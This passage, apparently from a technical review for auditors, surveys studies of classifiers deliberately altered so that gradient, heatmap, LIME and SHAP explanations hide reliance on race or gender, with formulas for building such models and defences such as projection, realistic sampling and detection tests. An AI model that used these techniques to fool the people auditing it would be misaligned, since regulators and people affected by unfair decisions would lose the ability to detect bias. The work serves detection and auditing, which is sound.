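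The examiner also needs to choose the right output to explain. A classifier turns one raw score per class into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between the scores. Srinivas and Fleuret show that a developer can therefore add any function of the input to all the raw scores without changing the probabilities. If the developer adds 5x₁ to every raw score, then at (1, 1) the attribution to x₁ will increase by 5 under the gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and SHAP. The methods would agree on this increase even though the added term has no effect on the prediction. The examiner can avoid this problem by explaining the probability instead of the raw score.

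Wang and colleagues recommend using several methods that are as varied as possible. This is good advice, but they left open whether one model could mislead all of them. Researchers have since built models that mislead several families of methods.

### Image classifiers with manipulated gradients

Gradient-based methods that fail together on one network may not fail together on another. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, altered three ImageNet classifiers, lowering top-five accuracy by about one percentage point. When they altered a VGG19 network so that GradCAM would highlight the border of every image, GradCAM became misleading on 89.2% of images and the plain gradient on none. The same kind of alteration to a DenseNet121 network made GradCAM misleading on 81.8% of images and the gradient on 92.1%. Comparing GradCAM with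 the gradient would thus have been useful for the VGG19 network but nearly useless for the DenseNet121 network.

A deletion test was more informative. Heo and colleagues altered DenseNet121 in another way, to lower the heatmap scores of the most important pixels. Perturbing pixels in the order given by the resulting false heatmap affected the prediction less than perturbing random pixels did. Following the original model's heatmap affected both models' predictions about equally, which suggests that the altered model still relied on the same parts of the image.

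In *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) used this type of manipulation to test a new method called DiET. They altered classifiers so that the gradient highlighted the top left corner of every image, without reducing accuracy. DiET looks for the smallest set of pixels that preserves the prediction when a uniform color replaces the rest, while retraining a copy of the model to cope with such replacements.

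Bhalla and colleagues tested the methods on images whose relevant pixels they knew. In one dataset, the relevant pixels formed a digit on a cluttered background. In the other, they were a faint patch of noise added to healthy chest X-rays. The classifier relied on this patch so completely that moving it to the pneumonia images cut accuracy from 100% to 0%. The table shows the overlap between each method's top pixels and the relevant ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

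| Method | Digits, before → after | X-rays, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DiET | 0.461 → 0.454 | 0.821 → 0.631 |
| FullGrad | 0.389 → 0.333 | 0.528 → 0.004 |
| GradCAM | 0.295 → 0.040 | 0.000 → 0.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.252 → 0.158 | 0.045 → 0.000 |
| Plain gradient | 0.117 → 0.002 | 0.017 → 0.000 |

The manipulation targeted only the plain gradient, but it also damaged GradCAM and SmoothGrad on the digits. On the X-rays, both had already failed before the tampering. FullGrad, which combines gradients from all layers of the network, held up on the digits but collapsed on the X-rays. DiET was the most stable method, though it lost almost a quarter of its overlap on the X-rays.

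DiET is stable, but it needs the training data and explains a retrained copy instead of the suspect model. The copies matched the manipulated models' predictions on 97% to 100% of images. This agreement is reassuring but doesn't guarantee that the explanations apply to the suspect model, because the altered BERT classifiers also matched their originals on 98% to 99% of examples despite having completely different gradients.

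Bhalla and colleagues didn't report results for integrated gradients or an ordinary perturbation method on the manipulated models, but they ran SHAP on the untampered ones. Its overlap there was only 0.036 on the digits and 0.016 on the X-rays. An examiner who used SHAP as the second method would probably have found a conflict with DiET or FullGrad on these classifiers before any tampering.

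## Models that behave differently off the data

An auditor who distrusts a gradient explanation can also run a perturbation method, which would probably have exposed the BERT classifiers with misleading gradients. That check is much weaker if a model behaves one way on real inputs and another way on everything else. LIME and SHAP build their explanations from artificial inputs, such as a loan applicant with one person's age and another person's debts. Gradient methods compute slopes at real inputs, but many of those slopes point toward combinations of features that never occur. A model can therefore decide by race for every real person, and both kinds of explanation can still make it look harmless.

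### How LIME and SHAP described the altered models

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, started with classifiers that each used a single sensitive feature. The COMPAS classifier rated defendants as high-risk if they were African American. The classifier for Communities and Crime, which covers 1,994 US communities, used the share of white residents, and the one for German Credit used gender. The researchers then altered each classifier so that it kept its rule for inputs that resembled real records but applied a harmless rule, based on one or two decoy features, to inputs that looked artificial. On German Credit the decoy was the loan rate as a percentage of income, and on the other datasets the decoys were made-up columns unrelated to race.

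Both methods ranked the sensitive feature first before the alteration. In one COMPAS example, the alteration changed LIME's score for race from −0.42 to 0 and its score for the decoy from 0 to 0.42. The table shows the share of test records for which the alteration moved the sensitive feature out of first place.

| Data | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% |
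| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | not tested |

When there were two decoys, LIME ranked them first and second for nearly every record. SHAP did better because its scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, which tends to spread credit over several features when none stands out. With two decoys, SHAP still ranked race first for about a third of the COMPAS defendants, so an auditor who used it to explain several decisions would probably have noticed that the model relied on race.

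The SHAP figures also overstate the deception somewhat. The models altered to mislead LIME matched the biased originals' predictions on every test record, but those altered to mislead SHAP matched on only 91% of COMPAS records, 80% of German Credit records and 75% of communities. If a decoy works like a coin flip, the harmless rule agrees with the biased one half the time by chance, so a mismatch on 25% of communities suggests that the harmless rule was deciding about half of them, and for those naming the decoy would be correct. A mismatch that large isn't inevitable, since Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, built similar models that matched on 97% to 99% of communities.

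Comparing LIME with SHAP would have helped reveal the tampering in some cases. Slack and colleagues found that models altered to mislead LIME didn't mislead SHAP, but models altered to mislead SHAP misled LIME to varying degrees. A disagreement about how much race matters to a model is worth following up, even though the two methods often disagree about ordinary models.

In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) tried to exploit this difference by multiplying each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. On COMPAS, the product still identified race in conditions where one of the two methods had begun to fail. But they didn't test a model built to mislead the product, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Multiplication is also an odd choice for an auditor, because a zero from either method makes the product zero. If LIME gives race 0 and SHAP gives it a high score, an auditor who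 looks only at the product will miss the conflict that should prompt an investigation.

### Data on a line

Gradient methods have a related weakness, which Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, explain geometrically. ("Manifold" here means the surface on which realistic inputs lie.) Two features are enough to show the idea. Let x₁ be an applicant's income and x₂ the tax paid, both measured from the average, and suppose that everyone pays the same tax rate. With suitable units, x₂ = x₁ for every real applicant, so the data lie on a line. Now compare an honest model with an altered one:

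$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 \qquad\qquad \tilde f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 10\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

The bracket is zero for every real applicant, so the two models always make the same decision, and no performance test on real data can tell them apart. Here are the scores for x₁ and x₂ at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0) where the method needs one:

| Method | Honest model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 0 | 11, −10 |
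| Integrated gradients | 1, 0 | 11, −10 |
| Occlusion | 1, 0 | 11, −10 |
| LIME, no penalty | 1, 0 | 11, −10 |
| SHAP, interventional | 1, 0 | 11, −10 |
| SHAP, conditional | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Gradient, projected onto the line | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The first five methods come from two families and agree perfectly on both models, so comparing them would reveal nothing. The real data fix only the output's slope along the line, where both features rise together. That slope is the sum of the two scores, which is 1 for both models. The data don't constrain the slope across the line, so a developer can set it to anything.

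Lin and colleagues' bound on changes in occlusion and SHAP scores doesn't help here, because the two models differ by 10 at the off-data input (1, 0).

Anders and colleagues use the same trick to hide discrimination. Their bank scores applicants with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. It then introduces a third feature, tax paid, which equals 0.4 times income, and adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax) to the score. The added term is zero for every applicant, so no decision changes, but the gradient is now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax. Gender's share of the gradient, ignoring signs, falls from 90% to less than 0.1%.

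They also prove a general version. Suppose inputs have D features but real data vary in only d directions. For any explanation a manipulator wants, there is a model that behaves identically on the data and whose gradient explanation has an average squared error of at most

$$\frac{d}{D}$$

relative to that target, once the scores are scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. With two features on a line, the bound is a weak 1/2. For the clothing images of the FashionMNIST dataset, which have 784 pixels, Anders and colleagues used 30 directions to describe the variation around each image, which gives about 0.04. The manipulator has more freedom in high-dimensional data because there are more directions that the data leave open. The theorem also covers gradient × input and a version of LRP.

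The researchers altered image classifiers so that the heatmap for every image showed the number 42. The heatmaps scored about 0.8 for similarity to the target, where 1 means identical. A single altered model produced misleading heatmaps with the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, although altering the BERT classifiers had little effect on integrated gradients. Accuracy fell by at most about a quarter of a percentage point on two simple image datasets and by up to 0.9 points on CIFAR-10.

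### Projecting explanations onto the data

The remedy that Anders and colleagues propose is to keep only the part of an explanation that lies along directions in which real data vary. If h(x) is the explanation and P is the projection onto those directions, the examiner reports

$$\hat h(x) = P\,h(x)$$

For data on the line x₂ = x₁, this means

$$P = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

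which replaces both scores with their average. The honest model's (1, 0) and the altered model's (11, −10) both become (0.5, 0.5). In the bank example, projection restores gender to about 88% of the total.

For real data, the examiner has to estimate the directions. Anders and colleagues did this for the simpler images by fitting a flat surface through each image's nearest neighbors in the training set. CIFAR-10 images were too unlike one another for this, so the researchers trained autoencoders (networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it), which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. The projected heatmaps of the original and altered classifiers looked much alike. When the researchers altered a classifier specifically to mislead the projected method, they were much less successful at producing the false heatmap than before. They consider handling larger images, such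 as those in ImageNet, an unsolved problem that would require a lot of computation.

Projection works because two models with exactly the same outputs on the data must have the same slopes along it, but models with nearly the same outputs can have different slopes. If a developer adds a low, rapid wave along the line, projection keeps the wave's steep slope even though the outputs barely change. The wave would have little effect on occlusion, although occlusion would fail on the altered tax model. An examiner who uses projection therefore still has a reason to run a perturbation method.

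### Making the artificial inputs realistic

A similar remedy for perturbation methods is to stop querying the model on unrealistic inputs. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, trained three data generators to imitate real records and used them to supply the inputs for LIME and SHAP. They also gave the altered models the same generators, so that the models might detect the new inputs too.

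Two of the generators made LIME much better at identifying the sensitive feature on COMPAS and German Credit, but not on Communities and Crime. Many features in that dataset are shares of a population that must add up to 100%, and the generators probably failed to reproduce constraints this strict. The third generator made LIME worse. With realistic samples, SHAP was less reliable than LIME because SHAP still splices part of a generated record into the original one. IME, an older method that estimates Shapley values by direct sampling, was fairly resistant without any change.

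This remedy requires records that resemble the model's training data, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want the law to guarantee inspectors access to that data. The examiner may also have to try several generators. On ordinary models, the new version of LIME gave considerably different explanations from the original, while the new version of SHAP gave very similar ones. A difference between the two versions is therefore a more promising warning sign for SHAP than for LIME.

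Conditional SHAP goes further, because in principle it evaluates the model only on inputs from the data distribution. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested it on a network that predicts income from census data. They altered the network to respond less to the "sex" feature, and it still made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. Ordinary SHAP gave sex a score of zero in the altered network, whereas conditional SHAP gave similar explanations for the original and altered networks.

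Whether ordinary SHAP was wrong here depends on the question being asked. The COMPAS classifiers used race for real defendants, so an explanation that omitted it was false. The altered census network apparently stopped using the "sex" feature and got much the same information from other features. Ordinary SHAP correctly shows that changing the entry for sex would hardly affect the network's output, while conditional SHAP correctly shows that knowing a person's sex still helps to predict it. A regulator concerned with indirect discrimination would care about the second fact, but it doesn't show that anyone hid anything.

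Conditional SHAP can also credit features that the model ignores, as Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) show in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*. They tested a model that outputs X₁ and ignores a second feature, X₂, which has a correlation of 0.85 with X₁. Conditional SHAP ranked X₂ above X₁ for more than 30% of inputs. On the COMPAS and Communities and Crime datasets, they gave altered models decoy features that were correlated with race, and conditional SHAP ranked a decoy first more often than it ranked race first.

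Their compromise, ManifoldShap, fills in missing features as interventional SHAP does but discards results outside a region Z of realistic inputs:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid \mathrm{do}(X_S = x_S),\ X \in Z\big]$$

ManifoldShap ranked the unused X₂ higher for only 4% of inputs. When Taufiq and colleagues changed the model outside the realistic region, that share rose to about 10%, compared with more than 50% for interventional SHAP. On the two real datasets, ManifoldShap ranked race first for most records and never ranked a decoy first. These tests favored ManifoldShap, however, because it used the same boundary between real and artificial inputs as the altered models. An examiner would have to guess that boundary. If the guessed region is too large, it includes artificial inputs, and if it is too small, the scores start to reflect correlations, as in conditional SHAP.

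Conditional SHAP is also harder to compute than ordinary SHAP, because the examiner has to learn how the features depend on one another. Frye and colleagues offer two ways to compute it. The first uses a generative model of the data, which can be reused for many classifiers. The second uses a stand-in network trained to predict the classifier's output from incomplete inputs. This was more accurate and needed about a tenth as many queries, but the examiner has to train a new network for each classifier.

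### Looking for different treatment of artificial queries

Instead of repairing the explanation, Carmichael and Scheirer test directly whether a model treats artificial queries differently. The examiner finds the real records closest to a query and looks at the model's decisions on them. Let d_same be the distance to the neighbors that received the same decision as the query, and d_other the distance to those that received a different one. The query's score is

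$$s = \frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{same}} + d_{\text{other}}}$$

If neighbors with the same decision lie at distance 1 and the others at distance 3, the score is 0.75. If the distances are reversed, the score is 0.25, and the decision looks out of place. The examiner then compares the scores of real records with those of the queries that LIME or SHAP generates. The table shows roughly how much lower the artificial queries scored on average.

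| Queries from | 3 unaltered models | 5 altered models |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | −0.05 to 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.25 |
| LIME | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.30 |

With SHAP's queries, any threshold between 0.00 and 0.12 separates the two groups, but with LIME's, the threshold has to fall between 0.11 and 0.12. Repeated runs typically varied by 0.01 to 0.02, so the perfect detection that Carmichael and Scheirer report for LIME may be partly luck. All the models also followed very simple rules, whereas an untampered neural network may behave erratically on inputs unlike its training data, which could raise its score.

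The test needs only final decisions from the model, so an outside auditor could run it. The auditor would also need real reference records, though a tenth of the COMPAS training records worked almost as well as all of them. The results became steady after about 1,000 artificial queries, which is a modest number, but a provider may charge for them or notice a sudden burst. Carmichael and Scheirer didn't test models that misbehave only occasionally, which would be harder to catch.

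They also used the scores to repair explanations by discarding artificial queries with suspicious answers and generating new ones. On COMPAS, this exposed the role of race. On one altered model for Communities and Crime, the repaired LIME moved the sensitive feature up only to second place.

### Comparing explanations on and off the data

The most informative comparison for this kind of tampering is between a method that stays on the data and one that depends on the model's behavior off the data. Two methods that both depend on off-data behavior can agree on a false explanation, even when one uses gradients and the other uses perturbation.

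A gap between an on-data and an off-data method can appear even when nobody has altered the model. On the unaltered tax model, ordinary SHAP gives the two features 1 and 0, and conditional SHAP gives them 0.5 and 0.5. The gap is 0.5 for each feature, compared with 10.5 on the altered model. Correlated features always leave some gap, so the examiner has to know how large it usually is.

Off-data inputs can also make ordinary SHAP wrong even without tampering. Frye and colleagues trained models to detect outliers among records with 20 features. The outliers differed from normal records only in that their first five features were inconsistent with the other 15. Every model was 100% accurate, but ordinary SHAP failed to give those five features the highest scores in a quarter of cases when the data had little noise, and in two-thirds of cases at the highest noise level. Conditional SHAP failed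 far less often.

In *Don't Lie to Me*, Alvarez and Menzies (2022) avoid some of this ambiguity by using LIME on both sides of the comparison. They query the suspect model only on a small sample of real records (256 of the 6,172 in COMPAS), so there are no artificial inputs for it to detect, and train a stand-in model on its outputs. They then run LIME on both models. If the suspect model behaves the same way on artificial inputs as on real records, the two sets of explanations should contain similar features.

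The overlap is the number of top features that both sets of explanations share, divided by the number that appear in either. Across ten tests, it was between 0.25 and 0.79 for ordinary models. For models altered as Slack and colleagues describe, it was at most 0.20 in nine tests and 1 in the other, which used medical survey data. A threshold between 0.20 and 0.25 would have caught nine of the ten altered models without a false alarm. This is good evidence that disagreement can reveal this kind of tampering, but the margin is narrow and the threshold is chosen with the results already known. The stand-in also has to imitate the suspect model well from a few hundred answers or fewer.

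An auditor may not need an explanation method to catch the crudest models. The altered COMPAS classifier for LIME rated every African American defendant in the test data high-risk and everyone else low-risk, so counting its decisions by race would have exposed it. A subtler model would show a weaker pattern. In that case, a method such as AXE, which like the count uses only real records, could help show which features predict the model's decisions.

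However, methods that stay on the data can't separate features that always move together. The honest and altered tax models give the same answer for every applicant, so no on-data method can distinguish them. Their difference doesn't matter while the tax rate stays the same. If the government raised the rate, real applicants would no longer fall on the line, and the altered model would start rejecting people whom the honest one accepts. The scores of 11 and −10, which misled the auditor about past decisions, would then correctly describe new decisions.

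## One model that misleads six methods at once

An altered model can mislead methods from more than one family. In the income and tax example, gradients, occlusion, LIME and ordinary SHAP all gave the same misleading scores, but that model was only a short formula. *You Shouldn't Trust Me* (Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result for trained neural networks. The researchers changed each network's weights to make a sensitive feature, such as gender or race, look unimportant, and all six explanation methods they tried then ranked that feature much lower. It is less clear whether the six methods were wrong about the altered networks.

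### Gender in the Adult data

The experiments used small networks, with at most nine hidden layers of 100 units, and four tabular datasets: Adult, German Credit, COMPAS and records from a bank's marketing campaign. Dimanov and colleagues tried to hide ten sensitive features across these datasets, one at a time.

They give the most detail for gender in the Adult data. In the table below, rank 0 is the most important feature and rank 13 the least. The figures are averages over ten networks, so some counts are fractions.

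| Method | Average rank of gender, before → after | People with gender in the top five, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 6.6 → 12.6 | 1,985 → 0.1 |
| Gradient × input | 4.3 → 11.5 | 4,485 → 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.9 → 11.4 | 4,511 → 5 |
| Guided backpropagation | 5.6 → 12.6 | 2,904 → 0 |
| SHAP | 4.5 → 12.0 | 3,821 → 0.1 |
| LIME | 4.4 → 10.6 | 4,029 → 29 |

An average rank of 3.9 is possible only if integrated gradients originally ranked gender in the top five for more than a fifth of the people. But gender rarely ranked first. SHAP put it first for 106 people and LIME for about one. These networks were therefore less extreme than the classifiers Slack and colleagues built, which based their decisions on a single sensitive feature.

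The changed rankings also appeared on records that Dimanov and colleagues had not used to alter the networks. The other nine features also moved down considerably.

Five of the six methods depend on the network's gradients, and LIME is the only perturbation method. SHAP is among the five because the version used here is Expected Gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines drawn from the data. LIME held up slightly better than the others, though the figure was only 29 people out of about 4,000. Occlusion and the sampling version of SHAP might have given different results.

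An examiner who compared the six methods for conflicts about gender would have had no more reason to suspect the altered networks than the originals. Gender's average rank differed between methods by up to 2.7 places before the alteration and up to 2.0 afterwards. Part of this narrowing is automatic, because a feature near the bottom of the list has little room to move, and averages can hide disagreements about individual people.

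### One prediction in ten changed

Dimanov and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small, but altering the model changed many individual predictions. The table shows the results on test records, with a range for datasets that have several sensitive features.

| Data | Change in accuracy, percentage points | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | −2.7 to −3.1 | 10.3% to 10.7% |
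| Bank marketing | −2.2 to −2.3 | 7.4% to 7.5% |
| COMPAS | −2.7 to −3.2 | 18.4% to 19.0% |
| German Credit | −4.2 to −5.8 | 15.9% to 17.7% |

The drop in accuracy can understate how many predictions changed, because new mistakes and new correct answers partly cancel. For gender in the Adult data, 10.3% of predictions changed, but accuracy fell by only 2.7 points. Since there are only two possible predictions, about 6.5% of people went from a correct prediction to a wrong one, and about 3.8% went the other way.

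An examiner with a copy of the original network would notice this quickly. The altered BERT classifiers, by comparison, differed from their originals on only 1% or 2% of examples. An examiner with only the altered network would see slightly mediocre accuracy and no obvious reason for suspicion.

The changed predictions also make the explanations harder to judge, because a network whose predictions change for one person in ten may really have changed how it uses gender.

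### Was the network still using gender?

Dimanov and colleagues consider two explanations for the low attributions and favor the first. The altered network may still respond to gender but have very flat slopes at the records being explained, in which case the low attributions are false. Or the network may not use the gender entry and instead get the same information from other features, as the census network that Frye and colleagues altered apparently did. The low attributions are then correct, although the network may still treat men and women differently.

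Two small models show how these possibilities differ. Let g be 1 for men and 0 for women, and let m be another feature that equals 1 for 90% of men and 10% of women.

$$f_{\text{flat}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-20(g - 0.5)}} \qquad\qquad f_{\text{substitute}} = m$$

The first model is an S-shaped curve. It is almost level at 0 and at 1, where all the people are, and steep halfway between, where there is nobody. Here are the results for a man with m = 1, using a baseline of zeros:

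| Quantity | Flat slopes | Substitute feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for g | 0.001 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients for g | 1.00 | 0 |
| Change in output when only g switches | 1.00 | 0 |
| Average gap between men and women | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The plain gradient can't distinguish the two models because of saturation, but integrated gradients can. LIME would normally detect the step as well if its samples included both values of g.

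In the experiment, gender fell far down the rankings from both integrated gradients and LIME. This fits the substitute-feature explanation better than the simplest version of the flat-slope explanation. Flat slopes remain possible, because a real network could have a steep step only for realistic combinations of the other features, and both methods often query the model on unrealistic ones. But the six explanations alone are weak evidence that the network still used gender, so support for that claim has to come from other tests.

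The best evidence that the altered networks still used the sensitive feature is their accuracy. For comparison, Dimanov and colleagues trained networks on data in which the feature had the same value for everyone, so these networks could learn nothing from it. The altered networks were significantly more accurate than the comparison networks and came close to the originals. Their advantage over the comparison networks also grew with the number of layers. If the altered networks had stopped using the feature, they should have been no more accurate than the comparison networks.

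This is a reasonable argument, but the two groups of networks may have differed in more than their access to the feature. Each altered network started as a fully trained network that used the feature and then received more training, so it could have kept other useful patterns from its earlier training. A large drop in accuracy from withholding gender in the Adult data would also be surprising, since the entries "husband" and "wife" reveal it for many people. The comparison would be fairer if the networks without the feature had the same starting point and the same amount of extra training.

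Dimanov and colleagues also examined partial dependence plots. A partial dependence plot shows the network's average output when everyone receives the same value v for one feature j and keeps their own values for the rest:

$$\mathrm{PD}_j(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\big(v,\, x^{(i)}_{-j}\big)$$

If the average output for "male" differs from that for "female", the network responds to the gender entry. According to Dimanov and colleagues, the plots show that the model "can change significantly with respect to the target attribute". This could mean that the altered network's output still varies with gender, which would support flat slopes. But the statement follows a remark that the network as a whole had changed little, so it may instead mean that the alteration changed how the network responds to gender, which would make the low attributions more plausible. A flat plot wouldn't show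 whether the network responds to gender either, because a feature that raises the output for half the people and lowers it for the rest can have an average effect of zero.

A third argument is that the altered networks show a different pattern of unfairness from the networks without the feature. The evidence for this is mixed. The text of the conference paper supports it, but one of its figure captions says that the results on one fairness measure resemble those of removing the feature. In an earlier workshop version, Dimanov and colleagues describe the corresponding results differently, saying that the altered network was more often the less fair one.

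A more direct test would be to change only the gender entry, as with the loan applicants. Some records would then be unrealistic, such as a woman listed as a husband, so the examiner should count the consistent ones separately. If many decisions changed, the low attributions would be hard to defend. If almost none changed, the network would no longer be using the gender entry directly.

The experiment shows that one alteration can lower a feature's rank under several gradient methods and LIME together. The accuracy comparison makes it likely that these methods described at least some of the altered networks incorrectly, but the low attributions could still be correct.

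### A correct zero for an unfair model

Even a perfectly correct attribution of zero doesn't make a model fair. Dimanov and colleagues illustrate this with five people and a model that looks at one ordinary feature and ignores age:

| Person | Deserves approval | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Young | Yes | Refuse |
| Mature | Yes | Approve |
| Mature | Yes | Approve |
| Mature | No | Refuse |
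| Mature | No | Refuse |

The model approves every deserving mature person and no deserving young person, and its accuracy is 100% for the mature group and 0% for the young group. Yet changing anyone's age would not change the decision, so every method that gives age a score of zero is correct to do so.

Five people are too few to judge a real model, but the example shows a difference between attribution and fairness that an auditor could easily miss. An attribution for age is about whether the model responds to the age entry, while fairness, on the usual statistical definitions, depends on how the model's decisions and mistakes differ across groups.

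Dimanov and colleagues compared the altered networks with the originals on six fairness measures and found no consistent pattern. Hiding a feature made some networks less fair and others fairer. In the workshop version of the paper, they report that networks with up to five hidden layers consistently became less fair, while the results for deeper networks depended on the measure. They call this surprising and do not explain it.

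An auditor who wants to know whether a model treats groups differently should therefore count its decisions by group, as with the altered COMPAS classifier, and compare error rates if the correct answers are available. Misleading attributions can't affect either result.

Substitute features also make unfairness harder to recognize. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports a user study in which participants worked with models that were biased either directly, through a protected feature, or indirectly, through a related one. People who tended to trust AI noticed direct bias as well as others did, but they were less likely to think the model unfair when the bias was indirect. If an alteration shifts a model from relying on gender to relying on marital status, even a truthful explanation may reassure some readers.

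### Transfer between heatmap methods

The image experiments by Heo and colleagues provide better evidence that the explanations were false. Their deletion test suggested that an altered network still relied on the same parts of the image as before. However, the methods they tested (GradCAM, LRP and the plain gradient) were less varied.

The alterations lowered the top-1 accuracy of VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 by about two percentage points, with individual losses between 0.2 and 3.1 points. Each alteration targeted either LRP or GradCAM and had one of three goals. The table shows how often it also misled the method it did not target, measured on 10,000 images.

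| Goal | Network | Target LRP: GradCAM misled | Target GradCAM: LRP misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight the border | VGG19 | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| | ResNet50 | 42.1% | 0.8% |
| | DenseNet121 | 35.7% | 0.4% |
| Lower the scores of the top pixels | VGG19 | 31.5% | 30.9% |
| | ResNet50 | 46.3% | 5.3% |
| | DenseNet121 | 62.3% | 1.9% |
| Move the heatmap's center | VGG19 | 49.9% | 66.3% |
| | ResNet50 | 66.4% | 0.8% |
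| | DenseNet121 | 66.8% | 21.8% |

On average, alterations aimed at LRP misled GradCAM on 45% of images, while those aimed at GradCAM misled LRP on 15%. Alterations aimed at LRP transferred more often in seven of the nine comparisons, and both exceptions involved VGG19. The percentages depend on thresholds that Heo and colleagues chose for each goal, but they used the same threshold in both directions.

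The asymmetry was even stronger when they tried to swap the explanations for two objects in images that contained both an elephant and a fire truck. When they altered VGG19 to mislead LRP, the explanations swapped under both LRP and GradCAM on about 95% or more of the images. When they targeted GradCAM instead, the LRP explanations swapped on at most 1%. The swap failed almost completely on DenseNet121, whichever method they targeted.

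Heo and colleagues suggest that manipulations transfer because all these methods use gradients in some form, but they don't explain why transfer is stronger in one direction. Because of this asymmetry, comparing LRP and GradCAM is more useful for detecting manipulation that targets GradCAM, which often leaves LRP unaffected, so the two heatmaps may conflict. When LRP is the target, both heatmaps may be misleading. An examiner usually won't know which method was targeted.

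Rieger and Hansen, who proposed averaging heatmaps as a defense, wrote that attacks generalize to all the methods they considered once the attacker can change a network's weights. The results above are less uniform, since some alterations hardly affected another method.

Methods that combine gradients from many points may be harder to mislead. When Heo and colleagues altered VGG19 until SmoothGrad's heatmaps looked clearly wrong, the network's top-five accuracy fell by around ten percentage points, which an ordinary performance test would probably catch. This result comes from one network and one kind of alteration, though, and SmoothGrad did badly on the altered BERT classifiers.

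A manipulator can also target several methods from the start. Noppel reports a manipulation of image classifiers that simultaneously affected the plain gradient, GradCAM and a related heatmap method, Relevance-CAM. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Applications in Cyber Security* (2022) reports that Hassan and colleagues tampered with the activations of language classifiers, which distorted explanations both from methods that use a model's internals and from methods that only query it.

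### Research on detecting altered models

Researchers have studied how to produce such models more than how to detect them. Noppel's April 2026 thesis reports no known work that deeply investigates how to detect models altered to change their explanations. Many methods detect models with altered predictions, for example by looking for unusual weights or unusual activity in individual units. Noppel expects similar techniques to work for altered explanations, but treats this as an open question.

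In early tests, Heo and colleagues found that adding random noise to a network's weights did not reveal that they had altered it. The original and altered networks lost accuracy at a similar rate as the noise increased, and the false heatmaps largely remained. They also managed to alter an adversarially trained network. Adversarial training protected GradCAM well against altered images in Noppel's experiments, but it apparently gives no comparable protection when the manipulator can change the network itself.

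Noppel also describes a repair that Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag proposed in 2024. The recipient of a suspicious model replaces one type of internal layer, which rescales activations, with another. This could remove the manipulation without detecting it, but it also changes the model's design. It is unknown whether the repair would still work against an attacker who expected it.

Noppel's statement is consistent with the results of Carmichael and Scheirer and of Alvarez and Menzies, whose tests detected many altered models. Those models applied one rule to real records and another to artificial ones, which Noppel classifies as manipulating the whole system. The tests check for this difference in behavior. The networks that Dimanov and colleagues altered have no separate rule for artificial records, so they might well pass these tests.

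AXE, which Rawal and colleagues tested on models of the same two-rule type, could be more useful because it needs only real records and the model's decisions. If gender predicts those decisions well, AXE will give a high score to an explanation that names gender, even if LIME and integrated gradients rank gender last. That conflict would be worth investigating, but it wouldn't show whether the network uses gender or a substitute.

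Theory suggests that no test will catch every case. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a review from May 2026, reports that fairwashing, or using explanations to make an unfair model look fair, remains possible even when the public can see all the predictions, as long as the auditor relies on explanations produced after the fact instead of inspecting the model. It also cites a 2023 result that detecting fairwashing is NP-hard under certain assumptions, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Hinns and colleagues likewise note that fairwashing can't be eliminated in general.

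These results are about the worst case and don't make detection hopeless in practice. Many real manipulations may be crude, and an auditor may also have information that an explanation doesn't provide, such as the training data, an earlier copy of the model or the decisions sorted by group.

### No test of all four families

No published experiment appears to run gradients, perturbation, activation patching and probing on the same deliberately altered model. Dimanov and colleagues covered the first two, with LIME as the only perturbation method. Noppel's tables of known attacks on explanations have columns for methods that use the model's internals, methods that only query it, counterfactual explanations and self-explaining models, but none for patching or probing.

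*What Do You See?* (2020) comes fairly close in scale. It compared seven explanation methods on 36 image classifiers, each altered so that a hidden trigger, such as a small gray square, changed the prediction whenever it appeared. The study measured how well each method located the trigger. This is a useful test of whether explanations can expose a tampered model, but it doesn't show what happens when somebody tries to mislead the explanation methods themselves, because the alterations targeted the predictions.

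Patching and probing could both help with the networks that Dimanov and colleagues altered, but patching would be more informative, because a probe could recover gender from the activations even if the network didn't use it. The examiner could run the same record twice, changing only the gender entry, and patch one layer's activations from one run into the other. If the decision changed, the gender entry would still affect it through that layer. In networks this small, though, it would be easier to change the entry and see whether the decision changes.

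## Gradient estimates and real patching inside language models

Attribution patching is a fast estimate of the results of activation patching, so if the two disagree about a component, the estimate is off. An examiner can measure the error and often explain it. Conflicts between methods that measure different things are harder to interpret because they have many possible causes.

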